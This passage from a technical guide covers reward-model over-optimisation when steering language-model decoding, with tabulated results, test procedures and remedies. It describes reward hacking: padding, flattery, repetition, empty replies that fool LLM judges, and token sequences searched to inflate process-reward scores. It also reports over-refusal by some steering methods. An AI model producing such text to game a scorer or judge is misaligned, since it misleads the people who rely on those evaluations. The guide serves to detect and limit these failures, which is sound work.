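Grading with the guiding scorer shows whether steering finds text that the scorer rates highly. It can't show whether the text is any better.

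Rashid and colleagues graded PARGS with a separate full-reply reward model. Their sweep on Reddit summaries gave these average rewards, with stated errors of 0.16 to 0.39:

| | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | w = 1.5 | w = 2 | w = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 5 | 0.12 | 3.31 | 3.65 | 3.72 | 2.20 |
| k = 10 | −0.02 | 3.35 | 3.88 | 3.88 | 2.65 |
| k = 15 | 0.61 | 1.04 | 2.07 | 2.21 | 2.88 |

These figures can be compared only with each other, since PARGS scored 2.36 in the main test. With 5 or 10 candidates, the reward falls sharply between w = 2 and w = 2.5. With 15 candidates, it is still rising at 2.5, although Rashid and colleagues write that the peak is at 2 for every k. The best w may therefore depend on k, so a developer who changes one should repeat the sweep over the other.

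A second reward model can expose errors in the one guiding generation, except those that both make. Shared errors are more likely if the two models learned from the same comparisons or started from the same language model, so a second model from a different family, trained on different data, is a better choice.

Language models used as judges have weaknesses of their own. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked models whether a reply matched a reference answer, then submitted replies with no content. On questions from many subjects, the judges accepted these replies as correct at the following rates:

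| Reply | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single colon | 77.2% | 49.2% | 4.7% | 1.0% |
| "Thought process:" | 73.0% | 67.0% | 28.9% | 0.5% |

Asking the judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote, didn't reliably help. Zhao and colleagues trained their own judges on 160,000 ordinary examples plus 20,000 replies cut off after the first sentence and labelled as wrong. Those judges accepted almost none of the empty replies. A judge that compares two replies side by side would probably notice an empty one more easily, but testing any judge beforehand with empty, off-topic and padded replies is still worthwhile.

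If a task has checkable answers, using a program to check them is the safest way to judge outputs. For open-ended requests, human ratings come closest to the true reward, but they are slow to collect and raters often disagree, so developers usually keep them for a small final check.

### The test step by step

1. Set aside several hundred prompts that played no part in training or tuning, and use the same prompts throughout.
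2. Generate a reply to each prompt without guidance, then at increasing strengths. Doubling w, K or n each time covers a wide range quickly. Change only one setting at a time.
3. At each strength, record the guiding score of the finished reply, the independent judge's verdict, KL divergence, length, repetition and relevance.
4. Plot these measures against the setting and against KL divergence, and find where the judge's verdict stops rising with the guiding score.
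5. Read 20 or 30 pairs of replies from just below and just above that point, with the labels hidden.
6. Compare the best two or three settings again on new prompts, because the winner's curse applies to settings as well as replies.

For sampled token-level guidance, the program can calculate the KL divergence at each step from the candidates' probabilities before and after steering, then add up the steps. For greedy guidance, the divergence at each step is the negative of the base model's log-probability for the chosen token. This is above zero even at w = 0 because greedy decoding differs from sampling, so only the increase from that baseline is due to the reward. For best-of-n, the bound log n − (n − 1)/n is usually close enough.

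The diversity score that Khanov and colleagues used is a simple measure of repetition. It multiplies the shares of two-, three- and four-token sequences that are distinct. If these are 90%, 95% and 98%, the score is 0.84. To measure relevance, an independent judge can rate how well the reply addresses the prompt, which is more informative than a coherence score.

Suppose a sweep over 300 prompts gives these invented results:

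| w | Guiding score | Win rate against unguided | KL divergence (nats) | Length (tokens) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 50% | 0 | 140 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 57% | 4 | 150 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 61% | 11 | 165 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 58% | 26 | 230 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 41% | 55 | 310 | 0.48 |

The guiding score rises throughout, but the win rate peaks near w = 1. The drop from 61% to 58% could be due to chance, but replies also become 40% longer and more repetitive at w = 2. The developer should therefore read replies from w = 1 and w = 2. If the judge favours long replies, the true peak may be below w = 1.

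### How many replies to judge

Rashid and colleagues averaged rewards over 100 replies per method. With 100 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so a true rate of 55% would be hard to distinguish from 50%. Reducing the standard error to 2.5 points takes 400 comparisons.

Using the same prompts at every setting makes small differences easier to detect, because the difference for each prompt varies less than the scores themselves. A paired test therefore detected PARGS's small lead over best-of-10 on summaries (p = 0.008), but not its lead over ARGS on dialogue (p = 0.46).

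Human evaluations are often even smaller. Six people compared PARGS with other methods on UltraFeedback prompts, with only 20 judgements per method. PARGS had 9 wins, 10 ties and 1 loss against ARGS, which is reasonable evidence of an improvement. It had 10 wins, 4 ties and 6 losses against controlled decoding, which could easily be chance.

Small samples can miss rare failures. If steering ruins one reply in 100, a sample of 100 replies has a 37% chance of containing none of the ruined ones, and a sample of 300 has a 5% chance.

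### Search against step-level scorers

Mathematics problems have known answers, so researchers can measure accuracy directly. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell and colleagues (2024) used a process reward model to guide Google's PaLM 2-S* on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. Beam search clearly beat best-of-n when few solutions were generated per problem. As the number grew towards 256, its advantage shrank, and it often did worse than best-of-n.

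The average combined opposite trends on easy and harder problems. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the base model solved them without help. On the two easiest levels, beam search became less accurate as the budget increased, while best-of-n did not. On the next two, beam search consistently beat best-of-n, and on the hardest level no method made much progress. They suggest that the scorer is mostly right about easy problems, so further search mainly amplifies its remaining errors.

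*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that guided search deteriorated more on harder problems. In one setting, repeated sampling without guidance overtook guided search at 4 samples and was about 20% ahead at 32. The two studies differ on which problems are affected most, so developers should plot results for easy and hard prompts separately.

Over-optimisation also depends on how well the scorer matches the base model. Snell and colleagues first tried a process reward model trained on a public set of GPT-4 solutions, and found it easy to exploit even with best-of-n sampling. They suspect that solutions from PaLM 2, their base model, differed too much from the training data. A sweep with one base model may therefore be a poor guide to over-optimisation with another.

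How much search a scorer can withstand depends on its accuracy. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, ran the same beam search with two scorers on 5,975 questions, using three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. With a process reward model, increasing the number of beams from one to four raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points. With the base model's own confidence as the score, accuracy didn't change on one model and fell by 3.9 and 5.4 points on the others. Dalal and colleagues estimate the largest number of candidates that is safe to compare as

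1 + exp(Δ² / (2σ²))

where Δ is the difference in quality between right and wrong candidates and σ is the standard deviation of the scorer's errors. If Δ equals σ, the limit is about 3 candidates. If Δ is 2.33 times σ, it is 16. The estimate is cautious, because it assumes that only one candidate is right. Four beams was the widest search they tested, so the process reward model's actual limit is unknown. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) found that wider beams left accuracy flat or reduced it on newer models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B.

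### Attacking the scorer directly

Developers can also test a scorer by trying to fool it. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) did this to open process reward models from the Skywork and Qwen families in three increasingly demanding ways.

In the first test, rewording or padding an existing solution should have barely changed its score, and the change was usually less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Pairing a solution with an unrelated question typically lowered the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model's score by about 0.8 but hardly affected the Qwen model's.

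The next test was a search for tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. One 100-token sequence raised the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model's average score from 0.24 to 0.95, and it also worked on problems not used in the search. These sequences consisted mostly of formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore". The larger Skywork model's score rose only from 0.29 to 0.35, and the Qwen model's fell. The Qwen model gives each solution the score of its weakest step, which makes the overall score harder to inflate.

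Finally, Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to maximise the scorers' reward on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Reward rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%, and they attribute 43% of the gain in reward to style. Accuracy had little room to fall on such hard problems, so the experiment shows reward rising without a matching gain in quality, but it doesn't show quality getting worse. In their earlier test, changing the style of existing solutions had little effect on the scores, so passing that kind of test doesn't guarantee that a scorer will remain reliable under optimisation.

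*Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) proposes testing whether a solution's score rises after a change that verifiably affects its correctness, and sorting the failures by type. Developers could test each new scorer on a collection of these failures before using it to guide generation.

### What reward models prefer at the level of tokens

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, on the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored every one of the roughly 128,000 or 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary as the answer.

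The reward models disagreed widely, even two from the same developer. One of these gave its highest score to "LOVE" and its lowest mostly to slurs and words about violence, while the other gave its highest to "freedom" and its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code. The language model that a reward model started from also influenced its ranking, which is further evidence that a judge should come from a different family than the scorer.

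Reward models also tended to favour common words. After allowing for how positive each word was, Christian and colleagues found this bias in 2 of the 10 models when the question asked for the "best" thing, 5 for the "greatest" and 8 for the "worst". In token-level guidance, the base model's log-probability already favours common words, so a scorer with this bias would strengthen that preference. That could make the text blander, though Christian and colleagues didn't test guided text.

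Christian and colleagues also compared the reward models with a website where 12,515 people had ranked about 7,500 things, people and concepts. On average, a reward model put about 65% of pairs in the same order as the human ranking, while two reward models agreed on about 78%. The website's users were not a representative sample, but some of the differences are worrying. The users ranked "Black people" about 200th, while the models ranked the term 6,591st on average. Christian and colleagues suspect that training for harmlessness taught the models to avoid such terms. Guidance could then steer replies away from mentioning some groups at all. Average quality scores would not show this, so the test prompts should include questions about those groups.

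Developers can run a small version of this test on their own scorer by listing the next tokens it scores highest and lowest for a few typical prefixes.

### Symptoms in the text

Padding is the easiest symptom to measure, and it appeared when Mudgal and colleagues selected blocks for helpfulness and harmlessness. But over-optimised text can also be too short. In the experiments by Snell and colleagues, heavy search sometimes produced solutions of only one or two steps. Zhao and colleagues discovered their empty replies when a training run collapsed and replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens as KL divergence surged. A large change in length in either direction is a reason to read samples.

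Repetition and stock phrases can appear even at a setting that looks well tuned. In an example that Khanov and colleagues generated at w = 1.5, a parent asks how to teach a child addition, and five sentences in a row in the reply begin "I think the best way to". Snell and colleagues found repetitive steps with little information at the end of some solutions. A diversity score detects repetition within a reply but not a phrase that opens every reply, so it helps to count the most common opening words across the whole sample.

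Broken grammar is more likely when the reward outweighs the base model's probabilities. Christian and colleagues searched for text that a 2-billion-parameter reward model would score as highly as possible, with no language model to keep it fluent. One result included "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" and scored 9.7, while the best single word for a similar question scored 4.6. Xu and colleagues got gibberish from ARGS, which shows that guided text can also break down. Perplexity under a third language model can detect broken grammar, but repetitive text often has low perplexity, so developers also need a measure of repetition.

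The evidence for flattery is indirect. Some of the highest-scoring text in that search contained congratulations and endearments, which suggests that the reward model gives warm text high scores regardless of its content. To test for flattery, developers can include prompts in which the user states something false and count how often the reply agrees.

Needless refusal is a known risk when guidance rewards safety. MOD, for example, refused two thirds of prompts. Reward models may also encourage evasive answers. In the single-token test, "depends" and "impossible" scored well as answers to both the best and the worst thing ever. Counting refusals on a fixed set of harmless requests at each value of w would show whether guidance makes refusals more common.

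### Whether benchmarks predict good guidance

Running a reward model benchmark takes much less compute than a sweep. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts covering areas such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good reply out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

Malik and colleagues then used each of 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 replies from Tulu 3 8B on seven other tasks. The benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with average performance on those tasks, so it is a good guide to which reward models suit best-of-n at n = 16. Part of this correlation comes from the wide range of models, and it may be weaker among the best ones. The experiment also doesn't show which models would still pick good replies at much larger n, where errors in the highest scores matter most.

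The benchmark was less useful for choosing a reward model for training. Across 17 PPO runs, reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similar results. Some high-scoring reward models did badly because they started from a different model than the one being trained. Nobody knows whether token-level guidance has the same problem.

Benchmarks predict best-of-n performance less well when preferences differ from person to person. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared reward models' rankings on benchmarks with their rankings in best-of-n sampling. The rank correlation was 0.26 for its own benchmark and 0.09 for two earlier ones. All its reported rank correlations are values that a ranking of six models can produce, so it may have ranked only six. If so, chance could easily explain differences of this size.

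These benchmarks also don't test the prefix scores that token-level guidance uses, because they use finished replies. Developers can use a benchmark to shortlist scorers, but they still have to run the sweep with their own base model and decoding method.

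## Limiting over-optimisation

The easiest way to limit over-optimisation is to reduce the reward model's influence on the text. Other remedies need a trusted judge, extra models or a different reward, and researchers have tried most of them only on whole replies.

### Gentler settings

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested ARGS at a range of guidance strengths w, using Qwen3-8B and HH-RLHF prompts. At each strength, GPT-4 compared 300 guided replies with unguided ones. There was no sign of over-optimisation at w = 0.5. As w rose towards 2, the average reward climbed, but the share of comparisons that ARGS won or tied fell below 40%. This is direct evidence of over-optimisation in token-level decoding, because the guiding reward rose while the replies did worse with an independent judge. Lowering w prevents it and needs no extra computation.

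Sampling a token instead of taking the one with the highest total also weakens selection. In the earlier example with ten equally good candidates, the greedily chosen token was overrated by 0.15 on average, while a token sampled at w = 2 would be overrated by about 0.02. But sampling also responds less to real differences in quality.

Reducing k helps less. In this example, going from ten candidates to five lowers the greedy figure only from 0.15 to 0.12. But a large k has little benefit either. When Wang and colleagues doubled k from 10 to 20, ARGS took 55 seconds per reply instead of 30, and the average reward went from 3.23 to 3.20.

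The equivalent for best-of-n is a smaller n. The true reward is usually flat near its peak, so stopping a little early lowers it only slightly. But all these settings weaken the reward's influence on every prompt, including those where the scorer is right.

### Soft best-of-n and best-of-Poisson

In best-of-n, a larger n brings in more good replies but also strengthens selection. Soft best-of-n separates the two effects by using a second parameter, w, to control the strength of selection. It generates n replies and draws one at random, with probability proportional to exp(w × reward). If three replies score 2, 1 and 0, their chances at w = 1 are 67%, 24% and 9%. At w = 0 all three are equally likely, and at a very large w the method is effectively ordinary best-of-n.

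*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that, at a fixed w, the KL divergence between this method's output and the best steered distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Extra replies therefore improve the approximation without pushing the text ever further from the base model. The developer still has to choose w, and setting it too high causes over-optimisation as before.

Khalaf and colleagues propose best-of-Poisson, which has only one setting, μ. The program draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many replies, so it generates μ + 1 replies on average. When rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as percentiles are, the KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats higher than that of the best steered distribution with the same average reward. This result concerns the proxy reward, so it doesn't protect against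 errors in the proxy, and the developer still has to find the right μ.

### Finding the peak with HedgeTune

HedgeTune, also from Khalaf and colleagues, calculates the peak point from a sample of replies that both the reward model and a trusted judge have scored. This calibration happens only once, so the judge can be one that is too slow or expensive for everyday use.

The method first replaces each proxy score with its percentile, u, among the base model's replies. The average true reward under best-of-n is then a weighted average over the sample, with the weights n × u^(n−1) given earlier. HedgeTune looks for the n at which the slope of this average is zero:

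sum over replies of true reward × (1 + n × log u) × u^(n−1) = 0

Suppose the true reward at percentile u is u − 0.5u^9. It rises with the proxy reward up to the 83rd percentile, where it reaches 0.74, then falls to 0.5 at the very top. Under best-of-n, the average of u is n/(n + 1) and the average of u^9 is n/(n + 9), so

average true reward = n/(n + 1) − 0.5 × n/(n + 9)

| n | Average proxy percentile | Average true reward |
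|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.450 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.625 |
| 6 | 0.857 | 0.657 |
| 20 | 0.952 | 0.608 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.531 |

The slope is zero where 1/(n + 1)² equals 4.5/(n + 9)², which gives n = 6.13. HedgeTune rounds this to 6.

The other two methods do about as well here if they use percentiles as the reward. Best-of-Poisson peaks at 0.649 with an average of 7.4 replies, and soft best-of-n with 100 replies reaches about 0.65 at w = 8. So a developer who can choose n freely gains nothing from the softer methods in this case, and soft best-of-n would waste most of its 100 replies. Soft best-of-n is more useful when a system already generates many replies for another reason.

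Khalaf and colleagues tested the methods in two settings. In the synthetic setting, Pythia-1.4B wrote 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post. The proxy matched the true reward except among the highest-scoring summaries, which it ranked in reverse. They measured the chance that the chosen summary scored at least 10% above a random one. On this measure, soft best-of-n with a tuned w did about 10% better than best-of-n from roughly n = 50, even when the reversal affected only the top 5% of summaries. HedgeTune found the peaks for best-of-n and best-of-Poisson.

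The second setting used prompts from AlpacaFarm, a collection for research on preference training, and a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model generated 12,600 replies to each prompt. A reward model trained on human preferences stood in for the true reward. The proxies had 44 million parameters and were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. Over-optimisation was worse with wrong labels and fewer comparisons. Where the true reward rose and then fell, soft best-of-n with a suitable w reached the same peak as best-of-n and then stayed almost level as n grew. In some runs, the true reward fell from the start, so the best setting was to ignore the proxy. In a few runs, it fell or stayed flat before rising.

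Those last runs show a weakness in HedgeTune. The slope is also zero at a minimum, so the equation could return the worst n instead of the best. Checking the true reward on either side of the answer guards against this. The single-turning-point theorem doesn't cover soft best-of-n, and the calculation for it can also be numerically unstable.

The calibration also needs enough replies near the top of the ranking. At n = 100, the winning reply usually comes from the top few per cent, and a sample of 1,000 replies has only ten in the top 1%. Above all, the result holds only while the prompts and models stay similar to those in the sample. A new base model changes which replies are common, and new kinds of prompt can expose different errors in the reward model. Even without such changes, a single n for all prompts will be too high for some and too low for others.

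### Several reward models instead of one

An ensemble scores each reply with several reward models, and disagreement among them can be a sign that a score is unreliable. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to combine the scores of five models. Suppose all five give reply A a score of 1, while four give reply B a score of 0 and the fifth gives it 6. Reply B has the higher average, 1.2 against 1, even though four of the five models prefer A.

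| Rule | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | **1.2** |
| Minimum | **1** | 0 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | **1** | −1.68 |

The mean lets one faulty model decide the outcome, and the other two rules don't.

Coste and colleagues used open models to repeat Gao and colleagues' experiments. The base model had 1.4 billion parameters, most of the proxies had 44 million, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true reward. They ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500. They saw no over-optimisation with the minimum or the variance penalty, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Over-optimisation still occurred with the plain mean when labels were wrong. At the largest n, ensembles scored about 30% higher than a single reward model with correct labels, and up to about 75% higher when a quarter of the labels were wrong. These percentages depend on where zero lies on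 the reward scale, and they were measured where a single model has had the most chance to fail.

Ensembles also reduced over-optimisation in PPO training, and eliminated it when Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty. Eliminating it with a single reward model required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance.

The five models shared the same pretraining and differed only in random details of the final training, so they probably shared some errors too. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested how much this matters. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five T5 models from scratch with different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each. At each size, all 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs, but two from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time on which of 16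 responses was best. Ensembles that mixed pretraining runs resisted over-optimisation better than ensembles from a single run, and both did better than a single model.

Neither kind of ensemble removed errors that every member made. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for general quality. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused stock answer formats. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains why adding members doesn't remove shared errors. As an ensemble grows, its mean score converges to the average of what its members have learned, including any bias they share. If five models have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, averaging their scores reduces the standard deviation to about 0.45, but if all five also overrate long replies by 1, the average still overrates them by 1.

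Eisenstein and colleagues also note that Bradley-Terry training fits only the difference between rewards for the same prompt, so all of a model's rewards for that prompt can shift by the same constant. If one of the five models scored everything 3 points lower than the others, the minimum would nearly always come from that model, and the ensemble would behave like a single scorer. To prevent this, they add a training term that pulls the two rewards in each pair towards a sum of zero.

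The main drawback of using several reward models is the extra computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) looks for other measures of uncertainty because they would need less memory and processing. The computation would be especially heavy at the token level. With 10 candidate tokens at each step (k = 10), five reward models would have to produce 6,400 scores for a 128-token reply.

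### Pessimistic sampling

Under the penalty that Huang and colleagues use in place of KL divergence, the best distribution is

steered(y) = base(y) × max(0, w × (r(y) − threshold))

where the threshold makes the probabilities sum to 1. A reply's probability now rises in proportion to its reward instead of exponentially. With rewards between 0 and 1 and w = 10, no reply can become more than 11 times as likely as before. Under the usual formula, the limit is about 22,000 times.

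The earlier example shows the effect. The padded replies, which made up only 1% of the total, were the worst, but the reward model scored them highest.

| Method | Best setting | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Best steered distribution with a KL penalty | w = 1.2 | 0.14 |
| Best-of-n | n = 17 | 0.52 |
| Pessimistic sampling | w = 9.1 | 0.64 |

The example suits pessimistic sampling because padded replies are much rarer than good ones, but the method can still fail. At w = 20 the average true reward drops to 0.44, and at w = 100 every chosen reply is padded.

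The algorithm needs only replies and their scores. It generates n replies to estimate the threshold, then generates up to n more and accepts each with probability proportional to max(0, w × (r − threshold)). At the best setting in the example, it accepts about one reply in 18. If it accepts none, it returns one more reply without selection, so n should be several times 18.

For a fixed w, Huang and colleagues prove that average quality can't fall below a certain level, however large n is. The developer can therefore choose n to fit the budget and tune only w. But the ideal w depends on the reward model's error and on coverage, and neither is known in practice. In tests on GSM8K, the performance of pessimistic sampling stayed essentially steady as n grew, unlike that of best-of-n. Yu and colleagues object that the method is too conservative because it suppresses rare replies whether or not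 the reward model has misjudged them. They note that it seldom beats best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

### Penalising unfamiliar replies

Yu and colleagues propose "caution", which lowers the score of each reply according to how unfamiliar it looks. They train a small network on ordinary replies from the base model to predict the reward model's internal representation of each one. The network predicts well on text like its training data and poorly on unusual text, so its error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity:

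cautious score = reward − penalty weight × prediction error

Training requires prompts but no human labels. Scoring costs about as much as a second pass through the reward model.

The tests used the same models as the earlier best-of-n results, with n up to 512. The prediction network was trained only on GSM8K, so the other two tests measure how well it performs on unfamiliar tasks. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

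| Test | Reward only | Prediction error only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the combined score keeps nearly all of its gain as n grows. Yu and colleagues describe the combined curve as rising throughout, but their table shows it falling 1.5 points from its peak. On the harder tests, choosing the most familiar reply and ignoring the reward worked best. Caution can limit the damage from a bad reward model but can't make its scores informative.

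Accuracy at n = 512 stayed between 80% and 81% when the penalty had 60% to 80% of the weight. The choice of prediction target mattered more. Predicting the output of a random network instead of the reward model's representation never gave more than 74.9% accuracy. A larger prediction network did slightly worse, probably because it predicted unusual text too well.

Some of the gain may be specific to tasks with a fixed format. In one published example, the reward model gave the highest score among 1,000 replies to a long, wrong solution that left out the required answer line. Caution lowered it to 996th place. In open-ended conversation, however, an unusual reply may simply be creative.

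### Stepping in only at uncertain tokens

Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization (GGRO) steers at a few positions instead of at every token. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, start from the observation that models tend to go wrong where they are uncertain. Like CARDS, their method watches the entropy of the next-token probabilities. When the entropy passes a threshold, it does the following:

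1. It calculates the gradient of the reward with respect to the tokens, which indicates how swapping in each possible token would change the score.
2. It inserts the token that the gradient favours most, called a nudging token.
3. The base model continues from there until the next uncertain position.
4. The method repeats this a few times, and the reward model picks the best version of the segment.

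Because the gradient proposes the token, the method can find openings that the base model would rarely write. Best-of-n can't do that.

The main test used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. In the safety test, an attacker had already written the beginning of a harmful reply, and the model had to continue it. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated helpfulness. MMLU-Pro is a set of difficult exam questions.

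| Method | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Helpfulness | MMLU-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 54.0% | 6.0% | 8.03 | 44.1% |
| ARGS | 43.1% | 4.0% | 8.12 | 51.4% |
| CARDS | 35.6% | 4.4% | 8.41 | 50.3% |
| Best-of-64 | 34.3% | 0.4% | 8.67 | 52.5% |
| GGRO | 26.2% | 3.6% | 8.75 | 54.0% |

GGRO's large gain is in safety, but it refuses more harmless requests than best-of-64, including a question about Minnie Mouse's home address. With 3-billion-parameter models, the safety advantage nearly disappeared. Attacks succeeded 59.4% of the time with GGRO and 60.5% with CARDS.

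Lin and Zhang also increased the computation for each method on MMLU-Pro. As n went from 2 to 48, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell, while its reward kept rising. GGRO's accuracy rose throughout, and its reward levelled off. But they tried at most eight versions of each segment, so its accuracy may peak at a higher number.

The entropy threshold has to be chosen carefully. Raising it from 1.5 to 2.0 cut the share of nudging tokens in the text from 9.7% to 6.3%, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 26% to 38%. GGRO needs access to the reward model's gradients, which a commercial interface may not provide. It was the fastest of three methods on long answers, taking 367 minutes for 100 MMLU-Pro questions, compared with 1,293 for best-of-64 and 1,455 for ARGS, but it was the slowest on short HH-RLHF replies.

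### Capping and reshaping the reward

The simplest change to the reward is to cap it. Wang and colleagues repeated their ARGS sweep with every score above 5 reduced to 5, and again with a cap of 2. Both versions got lower rewards than ordinary ARGS but did better in the GPT-4 comparisons at high w. With the cap at 2, there was no over-optimisation at any w they tried. A cap prevents a wrongly extreme score from counting for more than a good score that reaches the cap. When several candidates reach it, the choice among them depends on the base model's probabilities.

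A cap also hides real differences between good candidates. Stackelberg reward shaping is designed to keep the cap's protection while losing less information. It is named after games in which one player commits to a move and the other responds. Here, the developer chooses a reward and the steered model responds to it. Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward must lie between 0 and B, the best choice is to give B to every reply above a threshold and 0 to every reply below it. The threshold equals the average original reward that the resulting steered model achieves.

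Such a sharp step makes the reward very sensitive to small changes in the score, so the practical version uses a smooth curve:

shaped reward = B × σ(steepness × (r − threshold))

With B = 10, a steepness of 2 and a threshold of 3, scores of 1, 3 and 5 become 0.2, 5 and 9.8. A score of 50 becomes 10, barely more than the 9.8 for a score of 5.

For ARGS, the program recalculates the threshold from the k candidates at every step, which adds about 0.03 seconds to a 128-token reply that takes 14 seconds. For controlled decoding, the program reshapes the training rewards once, before training the prefix scorer, so generating a reply takes no longer.

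Shaping raised the average reward in every test with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For example, the average for ARGS on HH-RLHF with Qwen rose from 3.23 to 3.33. GPT-4 gave the shaped version a win or a tie in 66.8% of comparisons with the unshaped one, which is a clear lead unless ties were very common. The gain was smaller under some other reward models. When UltraRM scored replies guided by a Skywork model, the average rose only from −4.58 to −4.52.

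These comparisons used a value of w below the point where over-optimisation began. They show that shaping makes steering more effective in that safe range, but the evidence that shaping prevents over-optimisation comes mainly from the simple caps. The theory has the same limit because it treats the original score as the user's true preference, so only the bound B protects against a wrong score. Shaping also can't fix a scorer that doesn't work. Controlled decoding gave no meaningful improvement on Llama-3-8B-Instruct even before shaping, despite attempts with different reward models, more data and other network designs.

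### Which remedies apply to token-level decoding

| Remedy | What it requires | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower w, smaller k, sampling | A sweep | Token level |
| Smaller n | A sweep | Whole replies |
| Soft best-of-n, best-of-Poisson, HedgeTune | A sample scored by a trusted judge | Whole replies |
| Pessimistic sampling | About twice as many replies | Whole replies |
| Caution | A small network trained on typical replies | Whole replies |
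| Ensembles | Several reward models | Whole replies, and training |
| Caps and Stackelberg shaping | One to three extra settings | Token level |
| GGRO | The reward model's gradients | During decoding, on short segments |

An ensemble of reward models could in principle score prefixes too, with a penalty where the scores disagree. But the scores may differ because the rest of the reply is still undecided, as well as because of errors. The penalty could then suppress good openings that can continue in several ways.

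### A working order

1. Set up best-of-n with a small n, such as 8, and a full-reply reward model. If token-level guidance can't beat this baseline according to an independent judge, it isn't worth its extra complexity.
2. For token-level guidance, start with k = 10 and a w that is low for the scorer's range of scores.
3. Cap the token rewards at about the level that good candidates usually reach.
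4. Sweep w with the independent judge and choose a value slightly below the peak. Compare greedy choice with sampling at that value.
5. If the gain is still too small, try Stackelberg shaping, then repeat the sweep.
6. If quality falls even at a low w, the prefix scorer is probably the problem. Score blocks or whole replies instead of lowering w until the reward has no effect.
7. For whole replies, find n with HedgeTune or an ordinary search. If the best n is very small, add caution or an ensemble whose members come from different model families.
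8. Keep a way to turn the guidance off, and repeat the calibration whenever the base model, the scorer or the mix of prompts changes.
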